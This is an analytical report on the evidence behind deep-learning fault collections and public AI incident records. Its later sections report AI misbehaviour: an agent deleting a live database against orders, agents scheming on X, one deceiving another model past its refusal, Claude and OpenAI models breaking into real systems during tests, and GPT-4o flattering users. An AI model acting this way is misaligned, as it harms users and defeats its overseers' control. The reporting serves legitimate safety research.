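A collection can reproduce faults faithfully and still be a poor sample of the faults developers make. Of the 305 faults, 84% come from Stack Overflow, where people ask about programs that they can't get to work. Faults that a team solves on its own, or that come to light only after months of use, are unlikely to appear there. About 71% of the faults are in Keras programs, and the rest are in programs that use TensorFlow directly. None are in programs that use PyTorch, another major library for building networks. The task was classification in 218 cases (71%).

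The datasets are mostly small and familiar. Jahangirova and colleagues could identify an established dataset for 90 of the faults. Of these, 52 used MNIST, 11 used CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny photographs), and eight used the XOR function (a textbook exercise with four possible inputs).

The types of fault are just as uneven. Many of the 305 entries combine several faults, up to 13 in one case, for a total of 547. Wrong activation functions account for 76, wrong preparation of the data for 69 and missing layers for 41. Only 51 of the taxonomy's 92 types appear, and 16 of those appear only once. A tool with a few rules about activation functions can therefore do well on these collections without being much use elsewhere.

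Other evidence suggests that faults inside the model may be over-represented. *torchtest2* (2026) presents 18 automatic checks for PyTorch models, designed to catch silent faults, which spoil the results without causing an error message. The checks caught many injected faults. But in two independent collections of real silent faults, most of the faults were outside the model, and such checks examine only the model.

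### One recorded repair is a poor answer key

Even when a record is faithful, researchers who use it to score a tool may reject a valid answer, because a fault can have more than one repair. Suppose a network learns badly and the recorded repair was to lower the learning rate. A tool that identifies the loss function as the fault gets no credit, although changing the loss function might have worked equally well. No rule determines the right learning rate, and many combinations of settings give about the same accuracy.

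*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* compared four tools on 22 faults: the nine from DeepFD and 13 artificial ones. The main measure was recall, the share of the recorded faults that a tool identifies. If a repair changed three settings and the tool identified one of them, recall is one third. The best tool, DeepFD, had an average recall of 0.31.

The researchers then searched for other repairs:

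1. Start from the faulty model and make every available single change, such as doubling the number of training rounds or removing a layer.
2. Train each changed model ten times and average the results.
3. Add any model that does at least as well as the recorded repair to the list of acceptable answers.
4. Take the five best models that are no worse than the one they came from, and change each of them again.
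5. Stop after 48 hours, or earlier if no models are left to try.

This produced an average of 28 alternative repairs for each real fault and 69 for each artificial one, although it found none for four of the 22 faults. When any of these repairs could count as the correct answer, DeepFD's average recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61 overall and from 0.30 to 0.50 on the nine real faults. For one real fault, the developer's recorded mistake was the learning rate, but DeepFD had identified the loss function, so it scored zero against the recorded repair. At least one of the 25 alternatives involved the loss function, and recall on this fault rose to 0.5.

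The higher figure is probably too generous. For each fault, the researchers took the best recall across all the acceptable answers, and one artificial fault had 291. DeepFD can name only five types of fault and often names three or four at once, so it will sometimes match an acceptable answer by luck. A change can also help without correcting the original mistake, as when longer training makes up for a learning rate that is too low. If "fault" means root cause, the recorded repair undercounts correct diagnoses and the extended list overcounts them, and it is hard to say where between the two a tool's true score lies.

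The four tools ranked in the same order under both answer keys: DeepFD, NeuraLint, UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who only wants to rank tools, but DeepFD had an advantage because its makers chose the five fault types it looks for partly by counting faults in their own collection.

Language models score higher still. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* reports an average recall of 0.91 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 gave five to ten possible causes each time, and wrong guesses do not lower recall. The real faults also came from posts that had been public for years, so the model may have seen the accepted answers in training. Code from GitHub raises the same concern. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that training sets for coding models commonly include recent copies of public projects, and these copies will often contain the repair.

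In ordinary software, researchers can run tests instead of comparing repairs, but a wrong repair can sometimes pass the tests. SWE-bench is a popular set of real GitHub problems used to compare coding systems. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites two studies which found that many apparent successes on SWE-bench involved leaked solutions or tests too weak to reject a wrong repair. Success rates fell by more than half when these cases were removed.

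### Collections for newer kinds of software

Some collections from 2025 and 2026 come closer to the standard of Defects4J, but they cover different faults. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) covers PyTorch's compiler, which translates a model into faster code and sometimes changes the model's results without warning. It started with 116 confirmed faults and kept the 77 that had a clear repair by a developer and that others could reproduce on ordinary equipment. A testing technique gets credit for a fault if the developer's repair removes the problem it reported, so nobody has to compare lists of settings. These faults appear to meet the two conditions on code, and the conditions on training data hardly apply. But Jahangirova and colleagues excluded faults in the libraries themselves, so they would have left these out.

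Other collections concern agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The ordinary code around the model, called the harness, sends it text, interprets its replies and runs the tools. In *SelfHeal*, Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) collected 37 runnable agent faults, named AgentDefect, 36 of them from Stack Overflow. Most posts contained only fragments of code, so they wrote the missing code around each fragment, wrote a repaired version from the accepted answer, and added tests. They then used the collection to evaluate their own repair tool, which fixed 22 of the 37 faults. As described, this method satisfies the conditions on code, since the audit allowed makers to fill gaps if they left the posted code unchanged. But DeepFD's makers also worked from Stack Overflow posts and had a tool to evaluate, and only two of their 36 checked faults passed, so AgentDefect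 needs the same line-by-line comparison by outsiders.

In *AgentBug-Smith*, Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026) describe a more convincing collection, Live-Harness-Bench, which they built automatically from GitHub. Each of its 200 faults comes with the exact code before and after the developer's repair, and with a container that preserves the software versions the program needs. The only earlier runnable collection of harness faults they know of has 43 faults and took 150 hours of manual work. Fewer than half of the problem reports came with a developer's test, so a language model wrote many of the tests. Cheng and colleagues inspected 75 reproduced faults by hand and judged that the test showed the reported failure in 74 of them.

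The conditions on training data don't apply to a harness, which has no training data. The nearest equivalent is the language model, and Live-Harness-Bench's tests may also substitute fixed replies for the model's own. This is probably harmless for most harness faults. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 actively discussed reports from four agent projects and found that the failure depended on a particular reply from the model in 255 of them (8.4%).

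Even some of those 255 faults could be reproduced with a stored reply in place of the model. In one, a model replied "Assistant, how can I help you today?" when the harness expected a set format, and the program crashed. A stored copy of that reply will crash it every time. In another of the 255, OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed a task to a second copy of the model, which ignored its instructions and began to hand out tasks itself. A developer might try to fix this by rewording the instructions, but a stored reply would not change with them, so the test could not show whether the new wording worked.

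Live-Harness-Bench also has the problem of recording only one repair for each fault. The best of three repair agents, running on a small model from 2025, passed the tests on 19.5% of the faults. Cheng and colleagues compared its repairs with the developers' and counted only those that did the same thing, which left 9%. Some of the rest were presumably wrong but passed because the tests were weak, and others may have been good repairs that the developer had not thought of.

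None of these newer collections contains mistakes in how somebody trained a model. For those, researchers still depend largely on the five older ones.

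## What do records of incidents in use show, and what can they not show?

Defects4J and similar collections are built from developers' repairs, while other public records list harmful incidents involving deployed AI systems, whether or not anybody found the fault in the system. If a proxy is meant to stand in for failures in use, these incident records seem the natural thing to check it against.

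### Three databases built from the news

Three large databases cover AI systems of all kinds. On June 17, 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,505 records and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, held 2,249, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The third database, the OECD's *AIM* (2025), listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026.

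The collections differ in size largely because they gather cases differently. Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, and its *Apps and Summaries* includes a page for reviewing submissions. AIAAIC's editors also choose cases by hand. The OECD's monitor is automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service sorts more than 150,000 articles a day into events, of which about 1,000 concern AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one decides whether each remaining event is an incident (AI led to harm), a hazard (AI could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. Another model writes the summary and the labels. The OECD does not verify the articles.

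Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, combined the three databases and found that all three use publicly available news reports, so the number of entries depends on what journalists cover. Of 16 consecutive OECD entries from the first half of September 2026, eight were hazards, and four of those reported only what people had said. In those four, a bank's chief executive warned about job cuts, a central banker warned about reliance on a few AI suppliers, experts called for talks between the US and China, and two men disagreed about whether AI would halve the price of bitcoin.

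Entries also don't always match events one to one. Another of the 16 entries combines a break-in by OpenAI's test agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit, and two entries dated a day apart seem to describe the same Anthropic report about misuse of its models.

### What an entry leaves out

A typical entry in the OECD incident monitor describes a gang in Taiwan that used voice-changing software to pose as women and defrauded more than 20,000 people. The entry has a title, date, country and short summary. Labels give the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the task the AI performed, and a paragraph explains why the monitor classified the event as an incident. The entry doesn't identify the software or suggest that it had a fault, and the software apparently changed voices as its makers intended.

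Much of the AI Incident Database is similar. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) classes 64 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 (43%) as scams, political influence operations or synthetic sexual images. In most of these cases, someone used a working tool to hurt someone else, so there was no fault for a test to find.

When a system did fail, the entry seldom gives the technical cause. The AI Incident Database has an optional set of labels for causes, but these cover "potential" causes as well as known ones. Wang and colleagues list other facts that neither this database nor AIAAIC records, such as how independently an agent was working, how many actions it took between the last human instruction and the harm, and whether anyone could have undone the result. Readers usually have to guess which root cause a test should have caught.

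The databases also don't record exposure, meaning how much the systems are used, so failure rates can't be calculated from them. Without that information, a count may simply reflect where its compiler looked. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents come from Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton explains that reports of faked election videos prompted him to search the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

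It's also unclear how much the databases miss. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six in both. Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate fish populations. If each database had drawn its cases at random, independently of the other, the total would be about 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or 53, compared with the 30 they hold between them. But both depend on the news, so they are likely to share famous incidents and both miss any that no journalist heard of. The true total could therefore be far higher than 53.

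### A registry for agents

In *The Agent Incident Registry* (September 2026), Kumar, HN and colleagues tried to build a more careful record of agent incidents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including the existing databases, security advisories, court records and researchers' own disclosures, and found 602 candidates. Each record needed a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supported it. After they merged 115 duplicates, 487 records remained.

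Each record in the registry has two labels, one for how the event became public and one for whether anyone actually suffered harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly did real harm by deleting a live database after its user had told it not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. A paper on that attack called it a "real-world" exploit, but nobody documented any loss to a customer, so the registry classes it as a demonstration.

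| How the event became public | Records | Someone suffered harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

Only five of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations involved harm, roughly as one would expect, since researchers normally try to show that an attack works without hurting anyone. The figure for safety failures was 95%, but harmless failures may go unrecorded. If an agent tries to delete a database and fails, its user may carry on without reporting it publicly. The 95% therefore doesn't mean that an agent that goes wrong by itself nearly always does damage.

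The registry's headline figure covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved harm. The records include only cases that people chose to publish, so the 24% is not the probability that an agent, or an agent failure, causes harm. If researchers had published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would have fallen to 19% without any agent in use becoming safer.

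One security-research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved harm. When Kumar and colleagues left that site out, the share rose to 31%, and when they left out the ten largest sources, it rose to 40%. The incidents also differ greatly in size, but each counts as one record, whether it is a malware campaign with thousands of victims or one person losing files.

The same problem affects comparisons between levels of autonomy within the 336. Harm occurred in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of records about fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but 76 of the 83 records about assistants are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. In the full catalogue, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types. The shares became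 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Most of the pattern disappeared, although some of the groups behind these figures contain only one or two records.

The registry is still useful for discovering kinds of failure. Its 92 safety failures are evidence that agents do damage without an attacker, for instance by running destructive commands or publishing things without being asked. Many attack benchmarks never test for this. The registry has less information about causes. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any safeguards behaved, and no record establishes what tool access the agent had.

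The registry's makers work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they declare this as a conflict of interest that could affect which cases they collected and how they labelled them. One person assigned or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so there is no independent measure of how consistent the labels are. A security company has an obvious reason to want a long list of threats, but the makers repeatedly argue in their paper that the list can't be used to estimate risk, which such a company has less reason to say.

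### Are agents scheming more, or are people posting more?

Users sometimes post screenshots of an AI system misbehaving, which can make the incident public long before a journalist writes about it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for such posts. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, in which a system openly disobeys its user or hides something without any clear goal of its own.

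They narrowed down the posts in four steps:

1. Collect posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, used words associated with scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared conversation. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
2. Have a cheap language model remove the clearly irrelevant ones, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420.
3. Have a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images and score the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
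4. Combine posts about the same event and remove experiments. This left 698 incidents.

The paper's abstract describes the 183,420 as transcripts, but many are presumably jokes, complaints and ordinary errors that the cheap model let through. Even among the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, meaning the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. One scored 8 and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it.

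Two human reviewers scored 52 posts to check the model, and it agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked those posts to include examples of every behaviour, so the sample is a poor guide to the model's error rate on the full set, where genuine cases are rare. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one post in 500, it would produce about 370 false alarms among the 183,420 posts, or about 40% of the 895.

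Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. False alarms are unlikely to explain this, because they should grow roughly in line with the number of posts the model processes, which grew only 1.7-fold. Posts that mentioned AI alongside a negative reaction grew only 1.3-fold, so a general rise in complaints about AI does not fully explain the increase either.

These comparisons don't settle whether agents became more likely to misbehave. The number of incidents that such a search finds is a product of four quantities:

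*incidents found = agent runs × share that go wrong × share of those that users post with evidence × share of those posts that the screening catches*

Only the product of these factors is known. If people ran agents 3.5 times as often in the last month, and were 1.4 times as likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong, the count would rise 4.9-fold with no change in the agents' behaviour. These two numbers are invented, but growth in use is plausible because OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, came out during the period, as did several models designed for long tasks. Neither of the comparison figures measures agent runs. People can complain about AI in general without running an agent, but an agent can delete someone's files only if that person has given it access to them.

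Posting habits may also have changed. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. More serious misbehaviour would raise that share, but so would users learning to include the whole exchange in their screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that their method can't reliably track how inclined models are to scheme.

A study of Reddit suggests that the number of posts about a failure can be a poor guide to how many people experience it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in 163,487 posts and sorted them into 23 types. They then described the types to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. There was almost no correlation between how often people posted about a type of failure and how many users had experienced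 it (0.03). Thirteen of 16 users had met an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, but this made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit. Leaks of private information made up 2.5%, but only one user in 14 had experienced one.

With 14 to 17 users judging each type, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. The result also concerns differences between types of failure. Posts might still track changes in a single type over time if people's willingness to post about it stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did for scheming.

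The X study is much stronger as evidence that certain behaviours happen at all. Before it, researchers had seen several of them mainly in experiments, where critics could say that the set-up had provoked them. In one post, a coding agent asked another model to transcribe a video. When the model refused, the agent falsely claimed that the request was meant to help people with impaired hearing. Even so, the study is evidence of failures, and the faults behind them are uncertain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstood instructions could account for some of the worst damage, including deleted databases.

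Hardly any of these cases reached the older databases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of them in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor picked up the study from the news and filed all of its nearly 700 cases as one incident, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*.

### Counting the miles

Self-driving cars are the main exception to the lack of exposure data, because operators know how far their cars have driven. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The crash reports don't include total mileage, so a company may have many reports because its cars are dangerous or just because it has many cars. Reporting is also uneven,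 because some cars automatically notify their maker of a crash, while other makers may learn of one only when a customer complains.

Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, divided crashes by miles to get a crash rate for the company's first 7.1 million miles without a human driver. They found a little over two police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with nearly five for human drivers in the same areas. The bank choosing a digit reader would want this kind of figure.

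A fair comparison with human drivers still has to count the same kinds of crash on both sides, because NHTSA has estimated that the police never hear about some 60% of their crashes that damage only property. It must also involve similar roads, since driving is easier on a quiet motorway than in a city centre. These are disagreements about how to calculate a rate, but for chatbots and agents outsiders rarely have the numbers to calculate one at all.

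Crash rates also miss failures that don't end in a crash. The entries Atherton lists include reports of a Waymo car that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and another that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. An incident database can draw attention to such failures even though it can't show how common they are.

Knowing the exposure helps little if the event being counted is a poor proxy for danger. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their miles and their disengagements, occasions when the automated system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked above Waymo, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement against 13,000. But Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles in California, with six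 disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles. With so few disengagements, chance alone could account for Baidu's lead.

Waymo and its rival Cruise both argued publicly against the measure, and although they had an interest in the matter, their objections were reasonable. Companies had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. They also chose where to test, and a company that moved to harder streets to learn more would look worse. A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble adds to the count while making a crash less likely, so a company could improve its ranking by telling its drivers to wait longer. And once a car has no driver, nobody can take over, so the measure no longer applies when the technology reaches ordinary use.

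### When the developer has all the logs

An AI developer that searches its own records can avoid some of these problems, because it also has the runs in which nothing went wrong. A case from 2026 suggests that it is still hard to count the incidents or establish their causes.

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. This happened during security tests rather than ordinary use. The tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

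The company had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and staff noticed them only while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to flag 9.2 million for a Claude model to read. This search turned up the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

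Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real.

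The logs let researchers run an experiment that no public database can support. They restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the evidence it saw and watched what it did next. One model was much less likely to continue an attack when given extra clues that it was unauthorised. For another, stronger hints that the target was real made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. If a fault is defined as a root cause, the company had found the failures and learned a good deal about when they occur, but had only partly identified the faults.

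The transcripts give no obvious failure rate. The four incidents comprise seven runs, because one of them happened four times. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but that total includes huge numbers of transcripts from other kinds of work that didn't call for attacking anything. The first three incidents account for six runs among the 141,000 transcripts of the first search, or about one in 23,500, a rate nearly 3,000 times as high. Estimating how often a model in this situation attacks a real system would require knowing how many of the exercises had an open connection to the internet.

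## Why are public records of real faults scarce?

Suppose an engineer at the bank trains a digit reader of her own and sets the learning rate too high. Accuracy sticks at 10%. She tries a smaller value, accuracy rises to 98%, and she saves the program. The fault was real and took her an afternoon to fix, but nobody can study it because she never saved the version that failed.

Many training faults probably leave no public record. Jahangirova and colleagues note that GitHub projects often contain no intermediate versions of a model, because developers upload it only once it performs well. In ordinary software, a programmer often saves a fault without noticing it and repairs it months later, so the project's history contains both the faulty and the repaired versions. To leave an equally good record of a training fault, an engineer would have to publish the failed program, the training data,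 the repair and the version of every library used, and all of it would still have to work years later.

### Three thousand candidates for a hundred faults

Some faults do leave a public trace, but Morovati and colleagues could use few of the candidates they found when they built Defects4ML. They checked 1,777 candidates from GitHub by hand and kept 62 (3.48%). Of 1,296 Stack Overflow posts, they kept 38 (2.93%). The paper's introduction gives 5.3% and 3.34%, which don't match these counts. Most of the GitHub candidates were code changes whose descriptions suggested a repair, rather than problem reports (GitHub issues).

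These yields reflect several kinds of loss, so they are not the share of real faults that anyone can reproduce. Morovati and colleagues also rejected candidates that used Python older than 3.6, relied on a library other than TensorFlow or Keras, had descriptions in a language other than English, or had nothing to do with machine learning. Many Stack Overflow posts were how-to questions with no fault to reproduce.

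In another respect, the yields look better than they should, because a third of the candidates came from collections that other researchers had already sifted. Of the 798 Stack Overflow posts that Morovati and colleagues found themselves, only ten (1.3%) were usable. Earlier sifting didn't always help, though, as they could use none of the 169 faults they tried from the published data behind the taxonomy of deep learning faults.

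Losses compound from one stage to the next. The table shows how many of 100,000 Stack Overflow questions about TensorFlow or Keras would remain after each stage, based on the shares that Morovati and colleagues found and then on the later audit, which could confirm 12 of their 100 faults.

| Stage | Share that survives | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about TensorFlow or Keras | | 100,000 |
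| The asker accepts an answer | 38% | 38,000 |
| The post yields a usable fault | 1.25% | about 480 |
| The fault matches its source and reappears in the audit | 12% | about 57 |

That is about one question in 1,750. If every question concerned a fault and developers posted about one fault in 20 (an invented figure), the collection would hold about one in every 35,000 faults that occurred.

The result is rough because the 12% combines faults from GitHub and Stack Overflow, and nearly all of the 798 posts were the highest-scoring ones, which may be clearer than average or may just ask about more basic things. Many questions don't concern faults, so the table is a better estimate of how much searching a collection takes than of how many faults are lost. Nobody has measured the first loss, the faults that developers never mention in public, and it may well be the largest.

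### What it takes to run a fault again

Stack Overflow posts seldom include the training data. Some name a standard dataset such as MNIST or link to a file. For posts that did neither, Morovati and colleagues tried a popular dataset and dropped the fault if they couldn't reproduce it. This favours faults that show up on almost any data, such as a missing layer, over faults that depend on something unusual in the developer's data.

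Faults are also hard to reproduce when they depend on old software. Morovati and colleagues cite a finding that about 26% of TensorFlow's operations changed between versions 1.10 and 2.0, so a program written for one may not run on the other. Most of the GitHub projects they examined didn't fully list their required libraries, so the researchers had to work out the versions from dates. For instance, a repair made before March 5, 2018 could not have used Keras 2.1.5, which came out on March 6. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend containers, but someone has to make a container while the old versions are still available, and most of the older faults never had one.

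Random variation adds to the cost. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program can reach different accuracies, and a single comparison between a faulty and a repaired version proves little. A standard rule of thumb for the number of runs each version needs is

*runs ≈ 16 × (s / d)²*

where *s* is the standard deviation of accuracy between runs and *d* is the improvement that the repair makes. With that many runs, a statistical test at the usual 5% level will detect the improvement about 80% of the time. If accuracy typically varies by one percentage point and the repair adds one point, each version needs 16 runs. If the repair adds half a point, each needs 64, or 128 in total. At an hour per run, that is more than five days of computing for one fault.

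The audit applied a stricter rule to faults that only hurt performance. The worst of 20 repaired runs had to be at least as good as the best of 20 faulty ones. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a repair has to raise accuracy by nearly four standard deviations to have an even chance of passing. This guards against mistaking luck for a repair, but it also discards real faults with milder effects. The collections are full of MNIST probably partly because a small network trains on it in minutes, which makes repeated runs practical. A fault in the training of a large language model can hardly enter such a collection, because few outsiders could afford to train the model even once.

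Outsiders may be unable to reproduce even the failure when a model is hosted, meaning that it runs only on its developer's computers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days and later attributed the behavior to several training changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The failure and its probable cause are public, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the faulty version to check whether a new testing method would have caught the problem.

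### Secrecy and neglect

Companies have good reasons not to publish their faults. Doing so may expose valuable code or data that belongs to customers. If a model failed in conversation with a user, the best evidence is the conversation, which may contain medical or financial details. Publishing a root cause can give an injured customer evidence for a lawsuit. A company that reports its faults may also look less safe than a competitor that has just as many and reports none.

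Industrial faults can appear in the research literature without entering public collections. ShapeTracer, a tool that looks for tensor-shape faults, was evaluated on 60 TensorFlow programs that could not be released because they came from industry. Readers can learn how well the tool did, but they can't try another tool on the same programs.

After removing duplicates, Jahangirova and colleagues had 14 papers that seemed to offer real, reproducible faults, but they could use the collections from only five. Confidentiality explains only one of the nine exclusions, ShapeTracer. Another was gDefects4DL, a collection of 64 faults whose makers had promised an isolated environment for running each one. Both of its links were dead, and the makers confirmed the problem but had not provided access by the time the audit was submitted. The other seven papers didn't provide enough material. Most left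 out the repaired versions or didn't identify where each fault came from.

Researchers have lost more of the faults they collected to neglect than to secrecy. Academic careers offer little reward for maintaining a collection. A team gets credit for a new tool when the paper appears, so the collection needs to last only until then. Maintaining it for another five years takes time and some money, and brings few new publications.

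### What the law requires companies to report

Three recent laws require some AI developers to report serious incidents. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company that provides the system must report the incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred.

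Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Article 73 is therefore formally in force, but probably covers almost nothing before December 2027.

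The guidance is also late. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025. The Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft and a reporting template on September 26. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus passed.

The two American laws apply to developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which include injuries or deaths after someone steals a model's weights or its developer loses control of it. They also include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline.

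| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reports | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2, 2026, but in practice mostly from December 2027 | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The article does not require publication |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
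| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Annual reports from a state office |

European regulators may end up with records of real faults that researchers lack. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that a provider must investigate each serious incident. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The authorities can demand the training data and, if other evidence proves insufficient, the source code. Together, the faulty version, the data and the cause would make something close to a Defects4J record. But the authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them, must publish its decisions on breaches involving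 those systems. These decisions need only state the names of the parties and the main content, including any penalties.

A separate part of the Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the law required the report in this case but might not require one in future cases.

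All three laws concern severe events. A digit reader that misreads 45 cheques in 10,000 would not normally trigger any of them, and neither would most of the faults on Stack Overflow. Regulators may learn much more about rare disasters from these laws, but the laws will add little to the collections that researchers use to evaluate testing tools.

### Many reports and no rates

Aviation has had a confidential reporting system for half a century. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the incident to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

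The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can phone a pilot for details before they remove names and other identifying facts. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot sends a report within ten days. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and publishes many of them in a searchable database.

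Even so, it can't provide rates. As Kumar and colleagues point out, NASA itself warns that the reports can't be used to determine how often events happen in total or to establish a stable trend. Although the number of flights is known, nobody knows what share of events people report. A pilot who fears a penalty has a strong reason to file, while one who made a harmless mistake that nobody saw has much less reason to. If reports of runway errors doubled, there might be twice as many errors, or more pilots might have heard about the waiver.

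A similar system for AI could therefore help people discover kinds of failure, but it could not validate a proxy meant to predict failure rates. It would also be harder than in aviation to make reports anonymous and keep them useful. A pilot can learn from another's one-page account of a misread instruction because both fly similar aircraft under the same rules. An account of a network that trained badly is less useful without the program and data, and removing everything that identifies the company might remove those too.

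### What should stay private, and for how long?

The case against publishing everything is strongest for failures that an attacker can repeat. A prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of one model may also work on others, whose developers haven't heard of it. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. Publishing a conversation can also compromise a user's privacy even after their name is deleted, because details such as an unusual illness or a description of their employer may identify them. A company that knows its internal reports will become public may also write fewer of them, or look less hard for faults.

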